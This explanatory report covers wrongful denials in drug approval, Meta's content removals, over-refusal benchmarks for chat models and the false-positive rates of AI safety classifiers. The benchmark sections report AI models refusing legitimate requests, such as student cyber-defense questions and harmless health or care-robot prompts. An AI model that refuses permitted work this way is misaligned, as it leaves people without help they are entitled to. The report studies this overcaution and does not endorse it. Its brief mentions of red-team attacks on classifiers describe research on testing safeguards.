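In the working paper, Montazerhodjat and Lo put both errors on one scale, where 0 is no loss of health and 1 is death. Approving a useless drug exposes patients to side effects, which they score at 0.07 per patient for every disease. Rejecting an effective drug leaves patients with their disease. To measure a disease's severity, they add its deaths to the years that people live with disability from it, weighted by how bad the disability is, and divide by the number of people who have the disease or died from it. They assume that half of all tested drugs work. They also count the harm to patients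 during the trial and from the delay it causes, then look for the trial size and pass mark with the lowest expected harm.

| Disease | People with it in the US, 2010 | Severity | Best chance of passing for a useless drug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pancreatic cancer | 23,000 | 0.71 | 27.9% |
| Cirrhosis of the liver | 78,000 | 0.49 | 16.6% |
| Lung cancer | 290,000 | 0.45 | 14.6% |
| Hypertensive heart disease | 185,000 | 0.27 | 8.1% |
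| HIV/AIDS | 1.2 million | 0.10 | 2.8% |
| Diabetes | 23.7 million | 0.05 | 1.3% |
| Prostate cancer | 3.7 million | 0.05 | 1.2% |
| Chronic kidney disease | 9.9 million | 0.04 | 1.1% |

By this measure, the 2.5% standard is too strict for 20 of the 25 diseases and too lax for the other five, which are diabetes, prostate cancer, chronic kidney disease, breast cancer and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. Those five make up about three-quarters of all the cases on the list, so the standard looks mostly too lax if one counts patients rather than diseases. The 2019 version gives similar results, with a best figure of 23.9% to 27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2% to 1.5% for prostate cancer.

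For pancreatic cancer, the harm ratio is 0.07 divided by 0.71, or about 0.1. Under the threshold formula, a regulator should therefore approve any drug with less than a 91% chance of being useless. The best trial in the model has 1,027 patients in each group and rejects only about 1% of effective drugs. With a 2.5% standard, the same trial would reject about 19% of them and, by the model's harm estimates, lead to roughly five times as much harm after the trial ends.

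For the five diseases where the standard is too lax, the remedy is largely a bigger trial. The model's best trial for a prostate cancer drug has 2,414 patients in each group, compared with 1,345 in a conventional trial that gives an effective drug a 90% chance of passing. The larger trial can pass fewer useless drugs and still approve 98% of effective ones. The extra information reduces both errors, as the list of known firms did for the interpreter that checked outgoing invoices.

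These results depend heavily on the assumptions. If 60% of pancreatic cancer drugs worked instead of 50%, the best figure would rise from 27.9% to 51.2%. A single estimate of side effects also can't suit every drug. The FDA has since moved toward using this kind of prior knowledge more formally. *Considering some anti-Bayesian arguments in the context of FDA draft guidance* (2026) describes draft guidance for building such pre-study information openly into a trial's design and analysis.

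The working paper's analysis does not include blame, though commentators have used it as evidence of blame. FEE's *A Deadly Caution* (2015) argues that newspapers write about the victims of a bad drug, while those who die for lack of a good one lie in "an invisible graveyard". A Mercatus Center publication cites the working paper to support the claim that fear of blame has made the FDA too cautious.

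Fear of blame is a plausible explanation, but the analysis doesn't test it. Fear alone should make the standard too strict, or at least not too lax, for nearly every disease. Montazerhodjat and Lo found that the standard was too strict for deadly diseases and too lax for mild ones, as a fixed convention would be. They trace the usual figures to quality testing in manufacturing. Fear of blame might still help explain why the FDA has kept the convention for deadly diseases.

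Like the bank with one fixed threshold for all card payments, an interpreter can make this mistake even when nobody fears blame. Career concerns may contribute later, since an engineer who relaxes an inherited setting could be blamed for the next leak, while one who leaves it alone can point to the convention.

### Meta's removals before and after 2025

Meta uses automated classifiers and human reviewers to remove posts that break the rules of Facebook and Instagram. Removing a post counts as a denial, and as a wrongful denial if the post is harmless. Of the institutions considered here, Meta's system is the most similar to an AI model that interprets rules, because its classifiers have no careers but the people who set their thresholds do.

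In January 2025, Meta's chief executive announced in *More Speech, Fewer Mistakes* that the company would remove less content, and said that governments and traditional media had pushed "to censor more and more" (Zuckerberg, 2025). By then, social media companies were also under pressure to remove less. The National News Desk's *Meta says it's moderating too harshly* reported an earlier admission by Nick Clegg, then a senior Meta executive, that the company's error rates were too high. It added that social media companies faced more scrutiny under the incoming Trump administration over alleged censorship of conservatives.

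Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) reports that the company removed millions of posts a day in December 2024 and estimates that one or two in ten of these removals may have been mistakes. The estimate excludes removals during large spam attacks.

Meta then switched off automated systems that made too many mistakes, raised the thresholds of others and sometimes required several reviews before a removal. For less severe violations, it relied more on users to report posts. By the end of March 2025, mistakes in the United States had fallen by half. Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) puts the reduction at more than 75%, measured weekly.

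Meta could have made fewer mistakes by removing fewer posts, without getting better at telling harmless posts from harmful ones. If a company removes half as many posts and the same share of its removals are wrong, it makes half as many mistakes. eMarketer's *Meta's content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that between the first quarters of 2024 and 2025, removals for hateful conduct fell from 7.4 million to 3.4 million, and actions against bullying and harassment fell from 7.9 million to 5.1 million.

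Higher thresholds let some more harmful posts through, as expected in theory. Meta tracks prevalence, the estimated share of views that go to posts that break its rules. For violent and graphic content on Facebook, prevalence rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09% in early 2025. Meta attributed that rise partly to its efforts to reduce mistakes, and it attributed a further rise in the second quarter entirely to those efforts. It then took steps to lower prevalence. For most other kinds of content, prevalence barely changed.

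Prevalence of violent content on Facebook reached 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026, about three times the level before the change. Most of that increase can't be attributed to the new thresholds. According to Meta's *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), changes in how reviewers label samples accounted for much of that quarter's rise. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) shows that prevalence fell to 0.15–0.16% in late 2025 after adjustments to automatic detection, and Meta attributes the latest increase to real-world events. Social Media Today, however, argues that Meta is presenting greater exposure to harmful posts as a success.

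Meta began publishing worldwide figures on its mistakes in December 2025. Its main measure is precision, the share of removals that were correct. In the third quarter of 2025, precision was over 90% on Facebook and over 87% on Instagram. Even so, Nightingale's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'* reported more than 36.5 million wrongful removals on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) gives average precision of about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026.

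Precision is different from the false-positive rate. About one in ten of Meta's removals in late 2025 was a mistake, but the company wrongly removed fewer than one in a thousand of all posts. Both figures can be true because Meta removes less than 1% of what people post.

Overall precision is also a poor guide to precision on vague rules. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) reports that the company acts on hundreds of millions of pieces of spam on Facebook each quarter, but fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. Because the largest categories mostly determine the average, precision on incitement, where context matters more, could be much lower and barely change the average. This average is also not directly comparable with the December 2024 estimate, which excluded large spam attacks.

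Meta measures precision by sampling its removals and having people label them again. One-sided feedback makes this kind of check on denials necessary. According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), two people may review a post, with a third to settle disagreements. The reviewers work for the company whose mistakes they are counting, and outsiders can't check their labels.

Some gains may have come from better models rather than different thresholds. In the first half of 2026, the prevalence of nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08%. Meta credits the drop to language models that caught posts its older systems had missed. Precision on Facebook stayed at about its late 2025 level, whereas a stricter threshold would normally have lowered it.

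Whether blame caused Meta's earlier strictness can only be inferred. Zuckerberg had reasons to attribute it to outside pressure, and the company changed its political message, thresholds and methods at about the same time. No comparable group of users kept the old system under the new political conditions, so the figures can't isolate the effect of blame.

They do show how quickly people can change a model's strictness. Meta's classifiers had no incentive to be lenient, but wrongful removals in the United States halved within three months because executives wanted fewer of them. A company that runs an interpreter could make it more lenient just as quickly. It might have less reason to, because Meta's mistakes affected millions of users who could complain publicly and had politicians on their side, while a needlessly blocked invoice may annoy only one accountant.

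## Benchmarks of refusals of legitimate requests

Researchers have studied wrongful denials in chat models with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of labeled test prompts. A benchmark can show that a model refuses harmless requests and which kinds it refuses most. The people running the test usually can't tell whether unequal penalties caused the refusals, because they don't know how the developer trained the model.

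### XSTest

*XSTEST* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that share vocabulary with dangerous ones, divided into ten types of 25. Some use a violent word in another sense ("kill time"), apply it to a harmless target such as weeds, or use it about a video game. Others ask for the definition of a crime, the reasons for a historical invasion, the address of the White House or a fictional character's password. Two types mix discrimination with nonsense, for example by asking why white grapes shouldn't have children.

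A model that answered everything would get a perfect score on the safe questions, so the benchmark also has 200 unsafe ones, each made by changing as few words as possible in a safe question. For example, "kill a Python process", which means stopping a program, becomes "kill a person". A model that reacts only to the word "kill" will get one of the two wrong.

Röttger and colleagues scored the answers by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. In one partial refusal, a model objected to killing time at an airport and then suggested ways to pass the time there.

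| Model tested in 2023 | Safe questions fully refused | Safe questions partly refused | Unsafe questions fully refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama 2 without it | 14% | 15.6% | 97.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.8% | 0.8% | 23.5% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% | 97.5% |

These models are long out of date, but the comparison of system prompts is still useful. A system prompt is a standing instruction that precedes the conversation, so each pair of rows shows the same model under different instructions. The safety prompt raised Mistral 7B's refusals of unsafe questions by 64 percentage points and its full refusals of safe ones by about 9 points. Llama 2's prompt had a much worse tradeoff. It raised full refusals of safe questions by 24 points, although the model fully answered none of the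 unsafe questions even without it. The prompt might have shown some benefit against harder attacks. Llama 2's developers removed it after criticism that included an early version of this study.

Röttger and colleagues attribute these refusals to "lexical overfitting", meaning the models react to certain words rather than to the whole question. If "killing" appeared mostly in dangerous requests during safety training, a model could learn to refuse any request containing it. They couldn't check this, because the training data weren't public. Some refusals also suggest an overly broad rule. When asked how to kill someone in the game *Call of Duty*, Llama 2 refused even though its reply acknowledged that the question might concern a video game.

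### OR-Bench

Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) automated the writing of such prompts in *OR-Bench*. They had Mixtral 8x7B, an open model with few safety restrictions, generate 2,000 harmful prompts in each of ten categories, such as violence, privacy and self-harm. After removing duplicates, they had the same model rewrite each remaining prompt into five that should be harmless but likely to draw a refusal. Three other models then voted on whether each rewrite was safe. If they voted that it was unsafe, a model without safety moderation answered the prompt, and the prompt still qualified if the voters found the answer harmless.

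OR-Bench contains 80,000 prompts labeled safe. It also has a hard set of about 1,000 of these prompts that at least three leading models had refused, and 600 toxic prompts as controls. Across 32 models from eight families, refusal rates on the hard set ranged from 3.0% for Llama 3.1 70B to 99.8% for Claude 2.1. These rates are a poor guide to everyday use because the prompts were selected for having drawn refusals. Claude 2.1 refused 73% of the full 80,000.

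Errors in the "safe" labels are a bigger problem for the hard set than for the full one. Measured against expert labels, the voting models accepted 16% of harmful prompts as safe. Cui and colleagues calculate that if a tenth of the rewrites were harmful, which they consider an upper limit, 1.8% of the accepted prompts would be harmful. That is about 1,440 of the 80,000, more than the whole hard set. Leading models are more likely to refuse a harmful prompt than a harmless one, so the mislabeled prompts are probably concentrated in the hard set, where some "over-refusals" may be correct. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026), a study of how to train safer models, used only a hand-filtered subset of 962 OR-Bench prompts.

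Other labels are arguable. One OR-Bench prompt asks how to bring prohibited items into a secure area "safely and legally" for a demonstration. A security officer and a curious reader could reasonably disagree about whether a model should answer it.

### Why a correlation of 0.89 does not show the cause

Models that refused more of the toxic prompts in OR-Bench also tended to refuse more of the safe ones. The rank correlation was 0.89, where 1 would mean identical rankings. *BioTIER* (2026), a paper on a biology benchmark, cites this result as demonstrating that safety tuning causes over-refusal.

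The result fits the theory, since a lower threshold makes a model refuse more harmful and harmless prompts alike. But a threshold can be low for many reasons. A developer might have penalized harmful answers heavily, trained on too few harmless uses of words like "kill", or added an instruction to be careful. Cui and colleagues had no data on how any of the 32 models had been penalized. Harmful prompts mislabeled as "safe" would also raise the correlation, because a model that refuses harmful prompts would refuse those too.

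The correlation isn't universal either. Al Hasan and Biswas (2026), in *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff*, tested 21 open-weight models and found almost no correlation (−0.03) between refusing safe prompts and giving harmful answers to toxic ones. Unlike OR-Bench, they counted harmless advice in response to a toxic prompt as safe. Airavata, an Indian model, refused 41% of OR-Bench's safe prompts yet answered 12% of the toxic ones harmfully, while Qwen 2.5 7B stayed below 1% on both. *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026) reports a similarly weak correlation (−0.10) across 72 models given instructions for a care robot.

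If models differed only in their thresholds for refusing, the strictest ones would refuse the most safe prompts and give the fewest harmful answers. If they differed only in their ability to tell safe prompts from harmful ones, the worst ones would refuse more safe prompts and also give more harmful answers. In a group that varies in both ways, these patterns can cancel out, so a correlation near zero between the two rates doesn't refute the theory.

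A better test changes one thing about one model. Cui and colleagues did this by adding a system prompt that told four models to be helpful and safe. All four then refused more toxic prompts and more safe ones. GPT-3.5 Turbo refused about 35% more of the toxic prompts and 55% more of the safe ones, whereas Mistral Large refused about 20% more of the toxic prompts and only 10% more of the safe ones. This is good evidence that asking a model to be safe can cause over-refusal, and that how much it causes depends on the model. However, the test changed only an instruction and did not examine the effect of a penalty in training.

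OR-Bench also offers some evidence that refusals can rise or fall between versions of a model. Refusals on the hard set fell from 57% to 13% between the first and last tested releases of GPT-3.5 Turbo, though the last one refused only 62% of toxic prompts. Between Gemini 1.0 Pro and Gemini 1.5 Pro, refusals rose from 10% to 88%. Al Hasan and Biswas found less change within families. On a test about hate speech, over-refusal in small Llama models rose only from 6.6% to 8.6% over three generations. Over the same generations, small Llama models' refusals on OR-Bench's hard set fell from 87% to 31%. Whether a family of models appears to be getting stricter therefore depends heavily on the prompts used to test it.

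### Students defending computers

The prompts in XSTest and OR-Bench were written to provoke refusals. Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026), in *Defensive Refusal Bias*, instead analyzed 2,390 real, legitimate requests from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live computer systems from professional attackers. The three models in the study, all from 2024, refused 12.2% of the requests overall, with rates ranging from 6.6% for Llama 3.3 70B to 19.5% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

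*AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026) calls the 12.2% outright refusals, but by the paper's definition the figure also includes polite deflections and answers too vague to act on.

Software counts refusals by looking for phrases such as "I'm unable to". In a check of 200 replies, the software flagged 50% as refusals, while human reviewers flagged only 35%. The paper concludes that its rates are upper bounds, but the sample can't have been typical, since the software flagged only 12.2% of the full set. The reported 80% agreement between the software and the reviewers implies that about a third of the flagged replies weren't refusals and about 5% of the unflagged ones were. If the same error rates hold for the full set, the mistakes nearly cancel and the true refusal rate is also close to 12%. Comparisons between small groups of requests are less reliable.

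The models most often refused requests about system hardening (making a computer's settings more secure), at 43.8%, followed by malware analysis, at 34.3%. They refused no requests about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing any of 11 words such as "exploit" and "payload", compared with 11.2% of the rest.

The two groups contain different requests rather than matched pairs, although the paper calls them "semantically equivalent", so a student who writes "exploit" may be asking for something riskier than one who doesn't. The paper's further analysis also suggests that the refusals weren't simply a reaction to keywords. A statistical model given only whether a request contained the keywords or mentioned authorization could barely predict refusals, while one that used a numerical summary of the request's meaning predicted them well.

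### Did stating authorization backfire?

The models refused more often when students said they were authorized. They refused 21.8% of requests that included phrases such as "blue team" (the defenders), "authorized" or "our network", compared with 11.6% of other requests, although "our network" hardly states authorization. This comparison again involves different requests, and students may have mentioned their role mainly when asking for something that looked dangerous.

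When a request contained both an attack word and an authorization phrase, the refusal rate reached 50%. The published percentages imply that only about ten of the 2,390 requests contained both, so the figure could easily be due to chance.

Campbell and colleagues also tested this more directly. They had a language model remove mentions of authorization from the requests while keeping the technical content, and the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. This is better evidence, but the rewrites changed other things too. In the published example, a tool for a "cybersecurity competition try-out" became one for a "cybersecurity challenge", and the purpose of training "our cyber athletes" became "to enhance our skills". The study had no control group of requests reworded just as much but still mentioning authorization.

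The paper also describes the rewritten requests as ones that models had refused. If so, the models would have answered some of them on a second try without any change. Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, asked six newer models the same harmless questions four more times after a first refusal. Depending on the model, 2% to 15% of the questions then got both answers and refusals by a strict count, and 22% to 34% by a loose one. Chance could therefore explain some of the drop.

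*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) reports a similar effect in small models that were told of a legal authority, which makes a fluke less likely. The effect may also be partly reasonable, since an attacker can type "I'm authorized" and a chat model can't check. An interpreter can instead receive authorization from the operator's own records. These studies don't show how it would treat such authorization, but they show that developers shouldn't assume more context always leads to more approvals.

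### Answers between help and refusal

A model can often give part of what a user wants. *Health-ORSC-Bench* (Zhang, Huang et al., 2026) tests for "safe completion", which means answering a borderline question with useful general guidance but no details that could cause harm. For example, a model might explain why an overdose of a common drug is dangerous and where to get help, but leave out the lethal dose. The benchmark has 31,920 harmless prompts in seven health categories, at several levels of ambiguity. Among the 30 models tested, those tuned most for safety often refused up to 80% of the hard prompts. Larger leading models such as GPT-5 refused more than some smaller ones, so greater ability doesn't reliably reduce over-refusal.

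Scoring responses only as answers or refusals hides those in between. A developer could cut a model's refusal rate by making it give vague, unhelpful replies, or make it more useful without changing the rate. Interpreters can also do something between approving and denying, such as asking a person to confirm an email or removing a customer's name from an attachment. A test that allows only "approve" and "deny" would count a sensible request for confirmation as a wrongful denial.

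### Scores in 2026

XSTest no longer separates leading models. Stanford AIMS's *XSTest* page, which has results for 81 models, marks the benchmark as saturated. In August 2026, Jordan ran six commercial models on several benchmarks and counted a reply as a refusal only when two models from other companies both labeled it a refusal.

| Model | XSTest | OR-Bench, hard set | FalseReject |
|---|---|---|---|
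| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% |

The best and worst XSTest scores differ by only six questions. Models' scores still differ widely on OR-Bench's hard set and on FalseReject, a newer collection of harmless prompts that look harmful.

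These percentages cover only refusals that the models wrote themselves. For Claude Opus 5, a separate classifier run by Anthropic stopped another 17.4% of the OR-Bench prompts before the model could finish an answer. A user would have faced a refusal or a block on nearly a quarter of the prompts, and the model was responsible for only about a quarter of those. A low refusal rate for a model therefore doesn't guarantee that the whole product is permissive.

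Developers' own tests give much lower figures. Claude Opus 4.1 refused 0.08% of benign requests, according to the *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Anthropic's August 2025 report on the model. In its July 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5, Anthropic put the model's over-refusal rate "among the lowest" of any recent model. The gap between 0.08% and Jordan's figures of up to 45% comes largely from the choice of prompts, so neither is an estimate of how often an ordinary user will be refused.

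Newer models aren't always more permissive. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused more legitimate ones. In the care-robot test, Claude Opus 4.6 refused 33.5% of harmless instructions, compared with an average of 11.9% across all 72 models.

### What chat benchmarks leave out

Most of these tests measure whether a chat model will answer a question, not how it applies a written rule to an agent's action. XSTest gives the model no rule, so the model judges what is dangerous from its training alone. A refusal on XSTest therefore can't show how the model would interpret the rule about customer data.

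A model's refusals may not predict whether it judges a prompt safe. Gemini 1.5 Pro was one of the three models that voted on OR-Bench's prompts, and a prompt could pass only if at least two of them called it safe. As a chat model, Gemini 1.5 Pro refused 88% of the hard set. The other two models may have outvoted it on many of those prompts, so this doesn't prove that it was inconsistent. Cui and colleagues rejected Claude 3 Opus as a voter because its judgments were too conservative, and as a chat model it refused 91% of the hard set.

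The benchmarks also leave out the harm ratio. Röttger and colleagues point out that refusing some harmless questions can be reasonable if it makes a model much safer. A needless refusal also does far more harm when the user is securing a server during an attack than when the user is asking about a fictional character's password.

### What a direct test would need

A direct test would give an interpreter one open-textured rule and many pairs of actions. In each pair, the rule should allow one action and forbid the other, and the two should differ in a single relevant fact, as in XSTest's pairs. For the rule about customer data, one pair could be sending the invoice to the accountant and sending it to the impostor. Another could be sending a customer list to a delivery firm before and after its contract ended.

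Several people should label each action independently before any model sees it. Where they disagree, the testers should keep the case in a separate group and not force a label on it. A model's answers to those cases can show which way it leans when the rule is unsettled, but they can't count as errors.

To test the effect of blame, the testers would run the same cases under different penalties and change nothing else. They could state in the prompt that a wrongful approval is penalized 1, 10 or 100 times as heavily as a wrongful denial, or train copies of one model with those ratios. They should include a precise rule, such as a $200 refund limit, as a control. In theory, heavier blame will change few verdicts under the precise rule and many under a vague one.

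The interpreter should also estimate the probability of a violation, preferably in a separate call. The estimates would help testers distinguish a lower threshold for finding a violation from a broader reading of the rule, since only a broader reading should raise the estimates. The estimates may not reflect how the model reached its verdict, so testers could check them by adding a fact that should settle the case, such as a signed contract with the accountant.

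Testers would need about 430 legitimate actions per penalty to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in wrongful denials from 5% to 10%, if they tested different actions under each penalty. They could use fewer by running the same actions under every penalty.

Finally, the testers have to convert error rates into harm, using a realistic share of violations. Suppose that an interpreter under heavy blame denies 10% of legitimate actions and approves 5% of forbidden ones, while under equal blame it denies 2% and approves 20%. Violations make up half the actions in a matched test, but they might make up 2% in real use. Among 1,000 real actions, the interpreter would then make 98 wrongful denials and 1 wrongful approval under heavy blame, and about 20 wrongful denials and 4 wrongful approvals under equal blame.

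If a leak costs $5,000 and a blocked email costs $500, heavy blame raises total harm from about $30,000 to $54,000, so the interpreter has become over-restrictive. Heavy blame lowers total harm from about $21,000 to $9,900 if a blocked email costs $50, so the stricter interpreter is better in that case.

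## Measured false-positive rates of safety classifiers

A safety classifier is closer to an interpreter than a chat model is, because it only decides whether a policy forbids a request or a reply. Companies run these classifiers on real conversations, and some have published how often the classifiers block something. A few have also described how they traded false positives against false negatives, which the refusal benchmarks couldn't show.

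### From a written policy to a cutoff

*Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes how Anthropic turns a policy into a classifier. The policy, called a constitution, lists harmful and harmless kinds of content in ordinary language. The one for chemical weapons lists acquiring restricted chemicals as harmful and explaining high-school chemistry as harmless. A language model without safety training writes example requests and answers of both kinds, which are then translated and reworded for variety. Engineers train a classifier on the labeled examples to score how likely each text is to be harmful. The system blocks any text that scores above a cutoff.

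The classifier that checks replies gives a new score after every token, or word fragment, and one score above the cutoff stops the reply. The classifier therefore has many chances to stop a long harmless reply by mistake.

Sharma and colleagues set limits on false positives and then chose the cutoffs that caught the most attacks within those limits, rather than deriving the cutoffs from a harm ratio. The classifiers could raise the false-positive rate by at most 0.5 percentage points on longer conversations in WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, and by at most 5 points on OR-Bench's harmless prompts. Such a cap gives wrongful denials no weight until they reach the limit and allows none beyond it. A published false-positive rate may therefore partly reflect a target the developers chose in advance.

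The false-positive rate is also hard to interpret without the miss rate, the share of harmful items that get through. In *BioFirewall* (2026), a study of screening genetic sequences for hazards, Claude Haiku 4.5 never called a harmless sequence hazardous, but only because it allowed nearly everything, including the toxins. Claude Sonnet 5 declined to engage with 82.8% of the toxins and 37.6% of the harmless sequences. Claude Opus 4.8 declined to engage with 76.4% of the toxins and 6.6% of the harmless sequences.

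Sonnet 5 stopped nearly six times as many harmless sequences and slightly more toxins, though the difference in toxins could be due to chance. If that difference is real and one sequence in 100 is a toxin, Sonnet 5 is the better screener only when missing a toxin does at least 480 times as much harm as blocking a harmless sequence. A ratio that high could be reasonable for dangerous toxins.

A classifier's false-positive rate also depends on the kind of traffic it screens. A filter for chemical weapons will rarely flag poems or recipes by mistake, so its average rate depends mostly on how much of the traffic is about chemistry. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable rise in false positives on chemistry questions than on general traffic.

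As with Meta's removals, a low false-positive rate can still produce many mistaken flags. If one request in 10,000 seeks help with a weapon, and a classifier catches 95% of those requests but wrongly flags 0.05% of the rest, more than four-fifths of its flags are wrong.

### Anthropic's classifiers from 44% to 0.05%

The first version that Sharma and colleagues tested refused nearly half of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service. Later versions refused far less.

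| Version | What it blocks | Traffic | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prototype | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | Claude.ai | About 44% refused |
| Improved method | The same | Claude.ai | About 1.74% refused |
| Improved method, narrower policy | Chemical weapons | 5,000 Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more refusals than without it |
| 2026 system | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | A month of Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic | 0.05% flagged |

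These rates count every refusal, including any correct ones, so they are upper limits on the share of traffic that the classifiers wrongly blocked. For the prototype, the difference is probably small, because 44% is far higher than any plausible share of users asking about weapons.

Sharma and colleagues say they prioritized resistance to attacks when designing the prototype and setting its cutoffs. It came close to the theoretical case in which refusals carry no penalty. But most of its refusals turned out to be unnecessary for security. The improved method, applied to the same policy, refused about one twenty-fifth as much traffic and let fewer attacks through on a sample of the earlier tests. The attackers had targeted the prototype, so the comparison may overstate the newer system's security.

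The developers recalibrated the cutoffs, greatly expanded the list of harmless content, and created more varied training examples. If they had only raised the cutoff, the classifier would have refused less but missed more harmful content. The longer list of harmless content probably matters most for open-textured rules, because it marks where a prohibition ends.

The 0.38-point figure comes from about 19 extra refusals in 5,000 conversations, so chance could easily have made it 0.2 or 0.5. It was also measured under a narrower policy, which left less to block and partly explains the fall from 1.74%.

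*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes the successor, which ran on live traffic in December 2025 as a "shadow deployment", a trial in which a system normally scores requests without acting on them. It flagged 0.05% of traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% flagged by the researchers' own version of the older design. Between the same two systems, the number of serious weaknesses that testers found per thousand attempts fell by nearly three-quarters. The paper also compares the 0.05% with the earlier 0.38%, which suggests a nearly eightfold improvement but is a less close comparison.

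One improvement was that the new system's classifier reads each reply together with the request that led to it. The older system had one classifier for the user's request and another that read the reply alone.

The new system also checks traffic in two stages. A probe, which is a classifier that reads the chat model's internal activity and needs very little computing, scores every exchange. It sends about 5.5% of them to a larger classifier, whose score is then combined with the probe's. Fewer than one in 100 of the escalated exchanges are flagged. The probe can be set to escalate readily because its mistakes use only a little computing time and don't block anyone. Auto mode's fast first filter for agents' actions, which is instructed to err on the side of blocking, may be tolerable for the same reason if a more careful check follows.

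Cunningham and colleagues also penalized false alarms heavily when they trained the probe. Each training label covers a whole exchange, but the probe scores each token for harm, so they gave each token a weight that rises exponentially with its score. In a harmless exchange, the highest-scoring tokens therefore account for most of the penalty. The researchers also averaged the scores over 16 tokens so that one odd word couldn't trigger a flag.

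The probe trained with both changes missed the fewest attacks when the refusal rate on WildChat was held at 0.1%. A heavy penalty for wrongful refusals therefore doesn't have to make a classifier miss more attacks. Here it seems to have helped the probe learn which parts of an exchange were harmful.

Even so, the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did, although all of them had the same refusal rate on WildChat. A company that watched only the overall rate would not have noticed that scientists were worse off.

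### Nineteen guards on the same policies

Anthropic's figures cover only its own classifiers and traffic. In *POLY-GUARD*, Kang, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared 19 guard models, classifiers that companies and researchers offer for screening chatbot traffic. The team collected over 1,000 rules from more than 150 documents, such as the EU AI Act and bar associations' guidance. For each rule, language models wrote examples that broke it and harmless examples on the same topic, producing more than 100,000 examples in eight domains.

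For six of the guards, the table gives the share of violations each caught, followed by its F1 score. F1 combines that share with the share of flags that were correct. If half of the examples are harmful, a guard that flags everything gets an F1 of 66.7 and one that flags nothing gets 0.

| Guard | Finance: caught / F1 | Law: caught / F1 | Cybersecurity: caught / F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian 3B | 86.0% / 90.4 | 74.3% / 80.2 | 90.0% / 85.0 |
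| WildGuard | 77.1% / 86.5 | 63.8% / 76.4 | 86.2% / 80.2 |
| LlamaGuard 2 | 82.8% / 64.6 | 86.6% / 62.2 | 86.2% / 88.0 |
| Bedrock Guardrail | 53.0% / 64.1 | 33.1% / 46.0 | 79.7% / 80.2 |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 0% / 0 | 0% / 0 | 40.0% / 26.8 |
| Azure Content Safety | 0% / 0 | 0.3% / 0.6 | 1.8% / 3.3 |

LlamaGuard 2 caught more legal violations than any other guard, but its F1 score in law was lower than if it had flagged every example. If the sets are balanced, as Kang and colleagues intended, it must also have flagged most of the harmless legal examples. It caught the same share of violations in cybersecurity, where it was much more accurate.

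ShieldGemma 2B's moderate cybersecurity scores may come from flagging everything in some risk categories and nothing in the others. A guard that flagged everything in 40% of the categories and nothing in the rest would average 40% caught and an F1 of 26.7, almost exactly what ShieldGemma 2B got. Its scores on computer code fit the same pattern, with everything flagged in a quarter of the categories. Averages can't prove that this happened, but a guard could be useless in every category and still have an unremarkable overall score.

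The choice of rules in each domain could explain differences of a few points, but a range from 0% to 87% on the same legal examples is harder to explain by that choice.

Across the benchmark, Kang and colleagues found that guards often erred toward misses rather than false alarms, which is the opposite of over-restriction. Many of the misses probably have little to do with penalties, since a filter built to catch hate speech and violence wouldn't be expected to recognize insider trading. Still, the result counts against assuming that every safety classifier is too strict. A company that sells a general filter can lose customers over false alarms, and its customers may never notice what the filter misses.

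Models like gpt-oss-safeguard don't need retraining for each new policy. Sharma and colleagues tested a related approach by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet its instructions in the prompt. One version got instructions alone, another also had to reason before answering, and a third got 32 labeled examples. On the same 5,000 conversations, all three caused more extra refusals than the trained classifiers. They also let more attacks through and cost more to run.

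The trained classifiers therefore did better on both kinds of error. However, they had been trained on far more examples, and their developers had tuned the cutoffs. A prompted model that answers only "yes" or "no" gives its operator no score to which a cutoff could be applied. The result also comes from an old model, so it is weak evidence about how well current models can apply a policy they have just been given.

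### The launch of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic deliberately accepted many false positives when it released Claude Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. The model shares its underlying system with Claude Mythos 5, which the company gave only to selected partners because of its hacking abilities. Fable 5's classifiers covered cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a competing model. When they flagged a request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 was supposed to answer instead, and the user would be told.

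Anthropic said that it had tuned the filters conservatively to release the model both safely and quickly, and that they were "still stricter than would be ideal". The filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure includes correct flags and counts sessions rather than requests, so it isn't a false-positive rate. If a session had 20 requests and each was equally likely to be flagged, a rate of 5% of sessions would mean that about 0.26% of requests were flagged. The rate may also vary widely between users, since a biologist might trigger the filters far more often than a novelist.

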